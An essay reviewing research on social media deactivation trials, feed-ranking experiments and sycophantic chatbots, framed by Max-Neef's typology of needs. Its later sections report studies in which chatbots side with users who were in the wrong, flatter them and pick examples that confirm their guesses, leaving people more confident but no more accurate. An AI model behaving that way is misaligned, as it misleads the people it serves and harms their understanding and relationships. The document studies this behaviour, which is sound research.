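Zhao and colleagues took ChatGPT away from its users, following economists who had paid people to stay off Facebook and Instagram. If a feed meets a need, people who lose the feed should find that need less well met, at least until they find a replacement. If the feed gives only the sensation of meeting the need, they should be no worse off without it, and they may be better off if it was taking time away from something that does meet the need. They may still want it back because they miss the sensation. A good experiment therefore measures both how people get on without the product and how much money it takes to keep them off it.

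A clear loss or gain is more informative than no change. Someone who gives up bread for a month and eats rice instead does not go hungry, but that doesn't make bread a pseudo-satisfier of subsistence. Likewise, a person who leaves Facebook and starts texting the same friends may be no lonelier simply because Facebook was replaceable. These trials also usually measure the effect of leaving a platform while one's friends stay on it.

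### A month without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They assigned 580 people to deactivate it and compared them with 1,081 who did not, according to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a study of tools for controlling Facebook use.

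The people who left spent less time online overall, including on other social media, and more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. Their subjective well-being rose. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarized.

Facebook seems to have displaced affection, since people saw more of their friends and family without it. It seems to have helped somewhat with understanding, because people who lost it knew less about the news and evidently did not make up the difference elsewhere. But knowing the news is only a small part of what Max-Neef meant by understanding. The fall in polarization could mean that Facebook had also been giving people a distorted picture of their opponents, or equally that people paid less attention to politics without it. These results suggest that Facebook in 2018 was closer to an inhibiting satisfier than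 to a pseudo-satisfier, because it did inform people but took time from their relationships. Some of the time people gained without Facebook went to watching television alone, which resembles Max-Neef's own example of an inhibiting satisfier.

Participants needed an average of $180 to give up Facebook for a month, and many said they missed it, according to an American Economic Association article on the trial. After the month off, they valued it only $14 to $18 less, a drop of roughly 8 to 10%, but they went on using it much less than before. Allcott and colleagues take the drop in value as a sign that economists' usual methods overstate how much people gain from Facebook.

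If the benefits of Facebook were entirely illusory, a month without it should probably have reduced the value people placed on it by more than a tenth. But people may not have noticed that they were better off. Researchers can detect a slight average improvement across hundreds of people, even if no single person could distinguish it from the ordinary ups and downs of a month.

Paying people to quit a product also affects who takes part. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone who relied on it heavily would presumably have refused. Such trials may therefore leave out the people a product helps most.

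### Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger study in partnership with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* reports two experiments, one on each platform, with over 35,000 participants in total. Some participants stayed off the platform for the six weeks before the US presidential election, while the control group stayed off for only the first of those weeks. The outcome measure was an index that combined happiness, depression and anxiety.

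Six weeks without Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations compared with one week, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041. These effects are very small. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who spent six weeks off Facebook would have a better score than a random person who spent one week off it about 51.7% of the time. For Instagram the figure is about 51.2%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

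Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* puts these effects at 15% of the average psychological intervention's effect for Facebook and 22% for Instagram. The two percentages are probably swapped, because Facebook had the larger effect. With the order reversed, both figures imply that the average intervention improves people's emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations. A fifth of that is a respectable result for something free, though few people would notice it in themselves.

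The one-week control group makes the comparison fairer, since everyone had agreed to leave and knew what leaving was like. Zhao and colleagues used a one-day control group for similar reasons, to discourage people from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted and to reduce dropout in the control group. But if a single week off does some lasting good, comparing it with six weeks will underestimate the benefit of leaving.

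The averages may also hide differences between people. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and examining enough subgroups will turn up some that differ by chance. If the pattern is real, Instagram could be doing noticeable harm to some young women and almost none to most other users.

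The index measures emotional state, not needs, so it cannot show whether people had more affection in their lives or participated more in politics. The weeks before an election are also unusual. Leaving a feed full of campaign arguments could well make a person calmer and less politically active.

### Why reviews of these trials disagree

Dozens of smaller trials have asked people to give up or cut down on social media. The 2025 review *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* pooled trials of complete breaks. It found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*. The breaks ranged from one day to nearly a month, and longer ones worked no better.

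In 2024, Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and concluded that the effects of social media could not be distinguished from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, objected that Ferguson had ignored how long each intervention lasted. They reanalyzed the same experiments and concluded that cutting down or abstaining improves mental health. The blog Shores of Academia makes a similar criticism in *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, arguing that cutting down looks harmful only in short field experiments that do not measure mental health. It attributes this to withdrawal. People who give up a drug may feel worse for the first few days even if they later feel better than before.

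This explanation is plausible, but the 2025 review found no relationship between the length of a break and its effect. Dividing 27 experiments by length and outcome also leaves only a few in each group, and it is easy to find patterns in small groups after the fact. Discomfort in the first few days would also be weak evidence about the typology, because people can miss things that were good for them as well as things that were bad for them.

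Some effects may appear only after a trial has ended. In Zhao and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, people who took the long break did not differ significantly from the control group in how competent or autonomous they felt on the last day of the break. Two weeks later, they felt more competent and more autonomous than the control group, by 0.18 standard deviations on both measures.

The null reviews are also compatible with the election study, because a trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Pooling small trials helps only a little when they differ in length, platform and outcome. Most likely, an ordinary adult who takes a few weeks off social media feels very slightly better on average. This benefit is too small to show that feeds harm most people, but it is evidence against the idea that people would be emotionally worse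 off without them.

### Meta's week without Facebook

Meta ran its own deactivation experiment. Court filings by US school districts, which are suing the company over its products' effects on students, describe a 2020 study called Project Mercury that Meta's scientists conducted with the survey firm Nielsen. According to an internal document quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings allege that Meta then called off further work and decided that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results.

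According to The American Bazaar, Meta replied that it had stopped the project because the method was flawed, and that the results were not conclusive. Firstpost quotes a Meta employee who disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison".

Meta's objection is reasonable, since people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But it applies to every trial in which participants know they have quit, and the usual remedy is a better experiment, such as one in which the control group also leaves for a while. The news reports omit the size of the effects and the number of participants, so Project Mercury supports the direction of the other findings but adds little to what is known about their size. Its loneliness result is particularly interesting because loneliness is closer to the need for affection than anything in the election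 study's index.

### Habit as a reason to stay

Habit might explain why people ask for $180 to give up something that they are slightly better off without. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by school districts, quotes Meta employees who thought so. One internal document compares unpredictable rewards to slot machines and notes that they make behavior hard to extinguish "even when they provide little reward". According to another, when people can't count on finding something good, they open the app more often, but their use becomes "habitual instead of meaningful". This resembles the wanting without liking that Kirk and colleagues looked for in chatbot users.

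Lawyers selected these passages to win a case, and some record employees' suspicions rather than measurements. The brief also contains estimates. In a 2019 email, a senior executive told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that 3.1% of people on Facebook had severe "problematic use" and 55% had a mild form. Another Meta document defines the term as a reported lack of control over one's use that the person thinks is harming their life, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The mild form probably includes many people who just scroll for longer than they meant to, since it covers more than half of all users. The severe form is rare, but 3.1% of a billion users would be 31 million people.

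That order came in a related case that 29 states have brought against Meta. The company argued that its denials that its platforms are addictive could not be false, because "social media addiction" is not an accepted diagnosis. The court disagreed and left the question for trial, without deciding whether the platforms are addictive. Zuckerberg agreed in his deposition that problematic use is a real issue for a meaningful portion of users.

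The order also cites a 2023 Instagram presentation in which 56% of the teenagers surveyed said they had difficulty managing their time on social media. Those who reported that it interfered with their lives were about twice as likely to delete Instagram. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model of time people regret, so it is evidence of problematic use rather than false satisfaction.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

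People may also stay on social media because everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with college students who used TikTok and Instagram.

Experiments of this kind need respondents to say truthfully how much money they would accept to give up social media. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* describes a typical method in its 2025 survey materials. Respondents see a list of cash offers and say for each one whether they would leave Instagram for a month in exchange. The researchers then pick one respondent in a hundred, pick one of the offers at random, and act on that person's answer to it. Since the answers can't change the amount of the offer, respondents gain nothing by exaggerating. Someone who would leave for $40 but claims to need $60 will miss out if the offer is $50.

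The standard measure is how much each student would need to be paid to leave while everybody else stays. By that measure, Bursztyn and colleagues found that both platforms made students better off. But a person who doesn't use a platform that everyone else uses may be worse off than if it had never existed. Bursztyn and colleagues gave social exclusion as an example in a 2023 draft. When they included the effect on non-users, the value of both platforms became negative, and they concluded that active users can prefer a platform not to exist.

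Both answers can be rational. Suppose that the 20-year-old student values a month of her social life as follows, with invented figures:

| Who uses Instagram | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $50 |
| Everyone, including her | $30 |
| Everyone except her | −$10 |

She would need to be paid $40 to leave on her own, since leaving would take her from $30 to −$10. But she would pay up to $20 for everyone to leave, because that would take her from $30 to $50. The amounts differ because she is comparing her present situation with two different alternatives. If all her classmates feel the same way, an economist who uses the standard measure will record a benefit of $40 each, although each is $20 worse off than if nobody had joined. This can happen even if she has no habit and isn't wrong about anything.

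An ordinary deactivation trial would miss the problem. If the student left Instagram while her friends stayed, she would be lonelier, which would suggest that Instagram meets a real need, and it does while her friends are still using it. Trials in which people leave alone may therefore underestimate how well they would do if they all left together. Even the people who left Facebook alone in 2018 were slightly better off.

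Such a product is hard to place in Max-Neef's typology, which spreads belonging across affection, participation and identity rather than listing it as one of the nine needs. "Pseudo-satisfier" is the wrong word, because the student is right that Instagram keeps her in touch with people. But the spread of the app has weakened the alternatives. People no longer knock on doors, and invitations go out on Instagram.

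The arms race, which Max-Neef calls a violator of protection, is the closest parallel among the original examples. Each country's weapons protect it while its neighbors are armed, but all the countries would be safer if none had weapons. This parallel is an inference about how the two situations are structured, not about how bad they are. It weakens the objection that people choose their apps, because a student who joins to avoid being left out has chosen under pressure. But the dollar amount students would pay for everyone to leave TikTok does not show that young people find it harder to belong than they used to. Some might pay because they think it is bad for their friends' sleep.

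The table leaves out the case in which only one person uses Instagram, and whether students could escape by agreeing to quit depends on that case. If Instagram is worthless with nobody else on it, no one has a reason to go back, and the class would need to agree only once. If the first few people to return gain something, such as an audience, the agreement will tend to break down unless somebody enforces it.

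### Australia's under-16 restrictions

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, considers that the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and five other services. Companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026).

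eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave just before the law took effect with those they gave about three months later:

| Share of children | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
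| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Thought children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Well-being, self-esteem, psychological distress, sleep and time spent with friends in person did not change. These results provide little evidence about the effects of removing social media, because most of the children still had it. Half of those who still had an account said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Children can have several accounts each, which may help explain how companies closed millions of accounts while so many children kept at least one.

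The most interesting change was that fewer children thought their peers were on social media, and fewer thought those without it were missing out, although actual use had barely changed. This is what we would expect from the collective trap, because people lose less by being off a platform when others are off it too. One teenager reported feeling less left out "because more of my friends don't have social media now". However, parents were as worried as before that their own child might be excluded. eSafety had no comparison group of children outside Australia, and it suggests that publicity about the law may have shifted these beliefs.

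When asked how the law had affected them, 65.4% of the children said it had not, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. The negative answers are weak evidence against the idea that young people would be happier if everyone left, because a child who loses an account while most classmates keep theirs has in effect quit alone, which is the worst position in the student's table. A fair test would need most of a child's friends to be off the platforms at the same time.

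The law may also have left some children less protected. Among parents whose children had used social media in the previous month, the share who did not know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. A child who hides an account may be slower to ask for help when something goes wrong on it.

### Feeds, messages and groups

All of these experiments remove more than a recommender system. A person who deactivates Facebook loses groups and an easy way to reach acquaintances, as well as the ranked feed. Before the Australian law took effect, one child with a job worried about losing Snapchat because the staff used it to swap shifts, which has nothing to do with how Snapchat ranks videos. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* notes that most users' goals are narrower than giving up a platform. They might want to scroll less, for instance, but keep posting in a university group.

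A small overall effect could therefore hide opposing effects. If losing the feed improved people's mood by 0.10 standard deviations and losing the groups worsened it by 0.04, a deactivation trial would measure a net improvement of 0.06. That result would understate the harm from the feed and would not show the benefit of the groups.

The rise in messaging among Australian children was clear only among girls, who were using social media as often as before. They may have added the messages to their scrolling rather than moved their friendships out of the feed. To find out what the recommender contributes, researchers have to leave people's accounts, friends and groups in place and change only the ranking.

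## Experiments that change what a feed or chatbot says

Several teams have changed only how a social media feed ranks posts. Some worked with the platform, and others had users install a browser extension that reordered posts before they appeared. Researchers have similarly given the same chatbot model different instructions. These experiments are more informative than deactivation studies about the needs for understanding and participation, because they can show which posts and answers make a difference.

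### What people react to and what they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers had 806 American users install an extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

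The algorithm chose tweets that were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents. They expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological tweets and made readers 0.27 standard deviations angrier. They also made readers slightly happier (by 0.12), so the algorithm seems to have favored emotion in general. The political tweets it chose left readers feeling worse about their opponents and a little better about their own side.

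Overall, users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), but they wanted to see its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's internal tests had nevertheless found that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer. The political tweets resemble the content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that people react to without valuing, so that part of the feed looks more like a source of regretted time than a pseudo-satisfier.

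Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on users' wishes. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest. The tweets in this feed expressed more happiness and less anger. They were also less partisan, but almost entirely because the feed dropped tweets from the other side, and it contained about as many attacks on the reader's opponents as the algorithm's feed did. A feed that people approve of could therefore be worse for their understanding than one that annoys them. By inference, it is closer to Max-Neef's example of stereotypes, since it is comfortable and rarely shows what opponents themselves say.

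Breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility mostly fixed this. The simulation also chose from only about twenty tweets per user, half of them picked for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets could probably find some civil ones by opponents.

### Changing the feed for weeks or months

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, which may not last. The first large experiments on lasting effects took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election and were published in 2023. Researchers working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed and, in related experiments, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected polarization or political attitudes, according to the summary in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Users with the chronological feed did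 see different political content, and they used the platforms less.

Later experiments on X found some effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) left the feeds of 1,256 users unchanged for three days, then used an extension to move hostile political posts up or down in them for a week. A post counted as hostile if a language model found at least four of eight features in it, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices.

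Stray and colleagues ran the largest and longest of these experiments. For six months around the 2024 presidential election, they tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer.

| Change to the feed | What it affected | No detectable effect on |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | engagement up 0.14 standard deviations; views on policy and current events 0.12 more conservative | polarization, party identification, well-being |
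| Algorithm switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | nothing clear; engagement perhaps slightly down | political views, polarization, well-being |
| Fewer hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | feelings toward opponents 2.1 points warmer out of 100; less anger and sadness while scrolling | emotions reported afterwards, time on X, likes, reposts |
| More hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | feelings toward opponents 2.5 points colder; more anger and sadness while scrolling | the same |
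| Five alternative rankings, averaged (Stray and colleagues) | polarization down 0.03 standard deviations; slightly worse user experience; more time on X, less on Facebook and Reddit | news knowledge, well-being, empathy for opponents, support for political violence |

The 2020 experiment may have produced null results because it only switched the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who got the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists whose posts it showed them, and that people who switched it off kept following such accounts. Sample size probably doesn't explain the difference between switching the algorithm on and off, since about 3,800 people in their trial started on the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one. By the same reasoning, a month away from Facebook may not undo any effect that years of use have had on a person's opinions.

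However, a change in someone's views doesn't show whether they understand the world better or worse. The users who became more conservative may have learned something, or may have seen a one-sided selection of posts. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media, so a one-sided selection is plausible, but Gauthier and colleagues mainly measured opinions rather than knowledge. Someone can also feel warmer toward opponents without learning more about what they think.

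In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, even though the extension had hidden about nine-tenths of the hostile posts for some of them. People evidently don't reliably notice when a feed starts to affect how they see their opponents. The change in emotions may also have lasted longer than the final survey suggests. Piccardi and colleagues measured anger on a 100-point slider while people scrolled, but the final survey offered only five answers, from "never" to "all the time", so it could easily have missed a small difference.

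One ranking that Stray and colleagues tested was meant to make a feed more informative. It added posts from 95 credible news sources, matched to each user's interests, to make up as much as 15% of the feed. Polarization fell by 0.044 standard deviations, but participants knew no more about the news. This is surprising because people who left Facebook in 2018 ended up knowing less. Participants may have scrolled past the added posts or already known what was in them, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. The ranking also slightly worsened their reported experience.

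A more successful ranking moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up and insulting or outraged ones down. It reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations and raised trust in other people, without significantly worsening users' experience. These effects are tiny, and Stray and colleagues examined ten main outcomes, so the drop in polarization could be due to chance. However, estimated polarization fell under all five rankings, and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result.

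The alternative rankings were not obviously bad for business either. On average, they increased daily use by about 19 seconds on X and reduced it by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit. X's own ranking apparently wasn't maximizing the time these people spent there, so a company could improve its feed a little without reducing the time people spend on it. But users spent more time on X while their experience across the platforms got slightly worse, which is another reason not to treat time as a measure of satisfaction.

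### Whether liking and posting count as participation

Suppose a town council plans to close a library. The 20-year-old student likes a post against the closure, shares it and writes an angry comment. She expresses an opinion with the like and dissents with the comment, and both actions are on Max-Neef's list for participation. If she then joins a campaign that offers the council another way to save the money, she is also proposing and cooperating, and has some chance of influencing the decision.

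A like becomes a pseudo-satisfier of participation if it leaves a user feeling she has done her part when she has had no influence. It is the worse kind if that feeling keeps her home from the council meeting. But if she would never have gone anyway, the like has replaced nothing, and it has helped if the organizers find her through her comment and recruit her.

People don't even like most of the posts they see in a feed. Participants in Stray and colleagues' trial saw 196 million items and wrote 1.2 million posts and comments, about one for every 160 items. In Piccardi and colleagues' control groups, people liked about 5% of posts and reposted fewer than 1%. People who scroll are mainly watching others participate, which may serve the needs for understanding or leisure.

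Experiments on whether token support leads to real action are mostly more than a decade old. In *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?* (2013), Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh found that people who signed an online petition were more likely to give money to a related charity afterwards, but the signers may have cared more about the issue to begin with. In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza varied whether people gave their token support in public or in private. Those who gave it privately were more likely to do something more demanding later. The researchers' explanation was that a public gesture already satisfies the wish to look good, while a private one reminds people of what they value.

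If that is right, likes and shares are poorly designed to prompt action, because other users can usually see them. But a small charity donation is very different from years of political work, and neither experiment tested a modern feed.

There is better evidence that a feed can get people to vote. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) tested messages on 61 million Facebook users and checked a sample against public voting records. A reminder that included the faces of friends who had voted raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, while the same reminder without the faces had no effect. Max-Neef lists the ballot as a singular satisfier of participation, so Facebook helped the extra voters meet a real need. The effect was small and came from a message Facebook placed at the top of the feed, not from its ordinary ranking.

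The newer ranking experiments add little on this point. In Gauthier and colleagues' trial, 14.4% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a political activist afterwards, compared with 12.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. That difference could be due to chance, and people can follow an activist without helping one. Future trials could ask participants whether they attended a meeting, joined a group or contacted a representative, and check some of the answers.

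### Chatbots that take the user's side

A feed can mislead people by choosing which posts they see, but a chatbot writes its answer for one person, often after they have revealed what they hope to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

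In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Researchers had instructed the chatbot either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of it. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship than people with the disapproving one. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

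Two experiments with 1,605 people used invented quarrels and had similar results. Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a difference to these judgments. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people more certain and how much from criticism making them less certain. No one knows who was right in the 800 real quarrels, either. If some of those people had nothing to apologize for, the endorsing chatbot gave them the better advice.

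Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar pattern in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot did the opposite. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased. Talking to it also made them more likely to rate themselves above average in intelligence and empathy. However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that in those experiments, chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes.

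### Why confidence can rise without knowledge

To show that sycophancy damages understanding, researchers need a question with a known answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked what rule had produced them. The answer was "three even numbers", but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and how sure they were of it. A chatbot gave them a new example before the second and third rounds.

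Even a perfectly logical person can go wrong here. By Bayes' rule, each example changes the odds between two possible rules as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the example under the narrow rule ÷ its probability under the broad rule)

Suppose the student thinks the two rules are equally likely, and the chatbot gives her 8-10-12, which fits both. The narrow rule allows far fewer sequences, so each one is, say, four times as probable under it. The student's confidence in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 80%, and after another such example to 94%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has assumed that the chatbot drew its examples at random from everything the true rule allows, when it chose them to fit her guess. A random example such as 14-2-8 would have ruled out the narrow rule.

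Batista and Griffiths prove that, under these conditions, the conversation does not change a group's beliefs on average. If 100 students begin evenly split between the two rules and each gets examples that fit her guess, nearly all end up certain, but about half are still wrong.

The experiment broadly agreed with this analysis:

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
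|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

This experiment is the clearest evidence that a chatbot can act as a pseudo-satisfier of understanding. People who used the ordinary model became more confident, though hardly any of them found the rule. Calling the chatbot a pseudo-satisfier is still an inference, and the experiment covers only part of it, because people played for money for about five minutes and had no opportunity to come back.

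Flattery seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. Batista and Griffiths told another chatbot to praise people's thinking but gave it no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of its users found the rule, about twice the share with the ordinary model. A company that removed only the compliments could therefore fail to fix the problem.

The random examples didn't work well either, since 70% of the people who got them still missed the rule. Mostly these people learned that they had been wrong, which is somewhat useful in a puzzle and probably more useful in medicine. Participants also could not choose their examples, whereas someone using a chatbot at home can ask it for a case that would prove them wrong.

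### When sycophantic advice still helps

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of thirty. The decisions included investing, forecasting, updating beliefs and dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

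The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the views of people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to drive those people's views apart.

People with different values may have good reasons to choose differently, so moving closer together is not necessarily an improvement. But where there was a correct answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. This time, confidence rose along with accuracy.

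Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn from the chatbot's information and allow for its habit of agreeing. If users know that it always praises their plan, they can take faint praise as a warning. This fits the paper's finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. The extra-sycophantic chatbot reduced disagreement less, presumably because it flattered people more than they were used to, but its users still disagreed no more than people without a chatbot.

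The results differ from Cheng and colleagues' partly because the comparison was with no chatbot rather than a critical one. The information available to the chatbot probably matters too. It has plenty of information about investments that the user may lack, so even a slanted answer can teach the user something. But it has only the user's account of a quarrel with a flatmate. By this reasoning, sycophancy should damage understanding most when the user is the chatbot's only source.

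People may give better answers without understanding the problem better. Participants' choices moved closer together when the chatbot mentioned a number near the correct answer, and some participants may have copied it. To find out, researchers could take the chatbot away and give participants a new problem of the same kind. If they did no better than people who had never had a chatbot, the advice would have improved their decisions without meeting their need for understanding.

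### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments lacked. The main trial assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day for three weeks.

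People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than people who used the neutral one felt by theirs, and the feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. They did not feel better understood by other people, and their intellectual humility did not change. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others as before.

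In Max-Neef's terms, feeling understood belongs to affection, so these results suggest a pseudo-satisfier of affection more than of understanding. They also give some support to Meyer's fear that chatbots will distort what people expect of their friends. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation had two small effects. Participants expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them, and they felt less need to talk the matter over with anyone else.

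A further experiment with 1,099 people gives reason for caution about Cheng and colleagues' results. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who used a neutral one, and they could see that person's side just as well. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, about whether people felt they were in the right and would apologize. Still, the new results suggest that part of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the critical chatbot, which may have helped people.

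The evidence on whether people want more sycophancy is mixed. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may prefer about the amount of agreement that current chatbots give them.

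Companies might be able to keep some of what users like without misleading them. Rathje and colleagues found that validation made people enjoy sycophantic chatbots, while one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme. A chatbot could be kind to the student about her quarrel and still ask what her flatmate would say. That should help her understand what happened. It might do less for her need for affection, because in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial people became less satisfied with their social lives as the chatbot came closer to other people in making them feel understood.

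## Surveys that measure needs and follow users

Experiments with chatbots have rarely lasted longer than a month, and most participants talked to the chatbot because researchers asked them to. With surveys, researchers can follow people who chose a product themselves, sometimes for a year, and ask them directly about their needs. But people who choose a companion chatbot differ from people who don't, often in ways that also affect how lonely they are.

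### Why people go back to Facebook

The psychologists Kennon Sheldon, Neetu Abad and Christian Hinsch found in *A Two-Process View of Facebook Use and Relatedness Need-Satisfaction* (2011) that people who used Facebook more felt both more connected to others and more disconnected from them. They could see this because they scored connection and disconnection separately.

They explained it with two processes. Feeling disconnected leads people to open Facebook, and using Facebook makes them feel connected. To test this, they had participants stay off the site for 48 hours. Feelings of connection fell, but feelings of disconnection did not change on average. People who became more disconnected during the break used Facebook more afterward, while changes in connection did not predict later use.

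This can keep someone using a product that never meets the need that led them to it. Suppose the 20-year-old student feels left out on Sunday evening, opens Facebook and feels in touch with people for half an hour. If she is just as left out on Monday, she has the same reason to open it again, and she remembers that it helped. If Facebook had led to an invitation for Monday, she would have had less reason to open it.

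Hunger and eating follow the same pattern, and food is not a pseudo-satisfier, so the pattern alone does not show that Facebook is one. People who go without food get hungrier, but people who went without Facebook for two days did not become more disconnected on average. This is only weak evidence that Facebook was not reducing their disconnection, because two days is a short time and they could still phone their friends.

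*Adolescent Social Media Use through a Self-Determination Theory Lens* (2024), a review by Monique West, Simon Rice and Dianne Vella-Brodrick, similarly found that social media can both support and frustrate each of the theory's three needs. Diary studies suggest that the effects depend largely on the adolescent. Ine Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch teenagers six times a day for a week. After scrolling through other people's posts and messages, 46% of them tended to feel better, 10% felt worse and 44% felt no different. The diaries recorded momentary happiness, not whether needs were met, so the 46% may have felt better without becoming closer to anyone.

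### Feeling close to a chatbot while lonely

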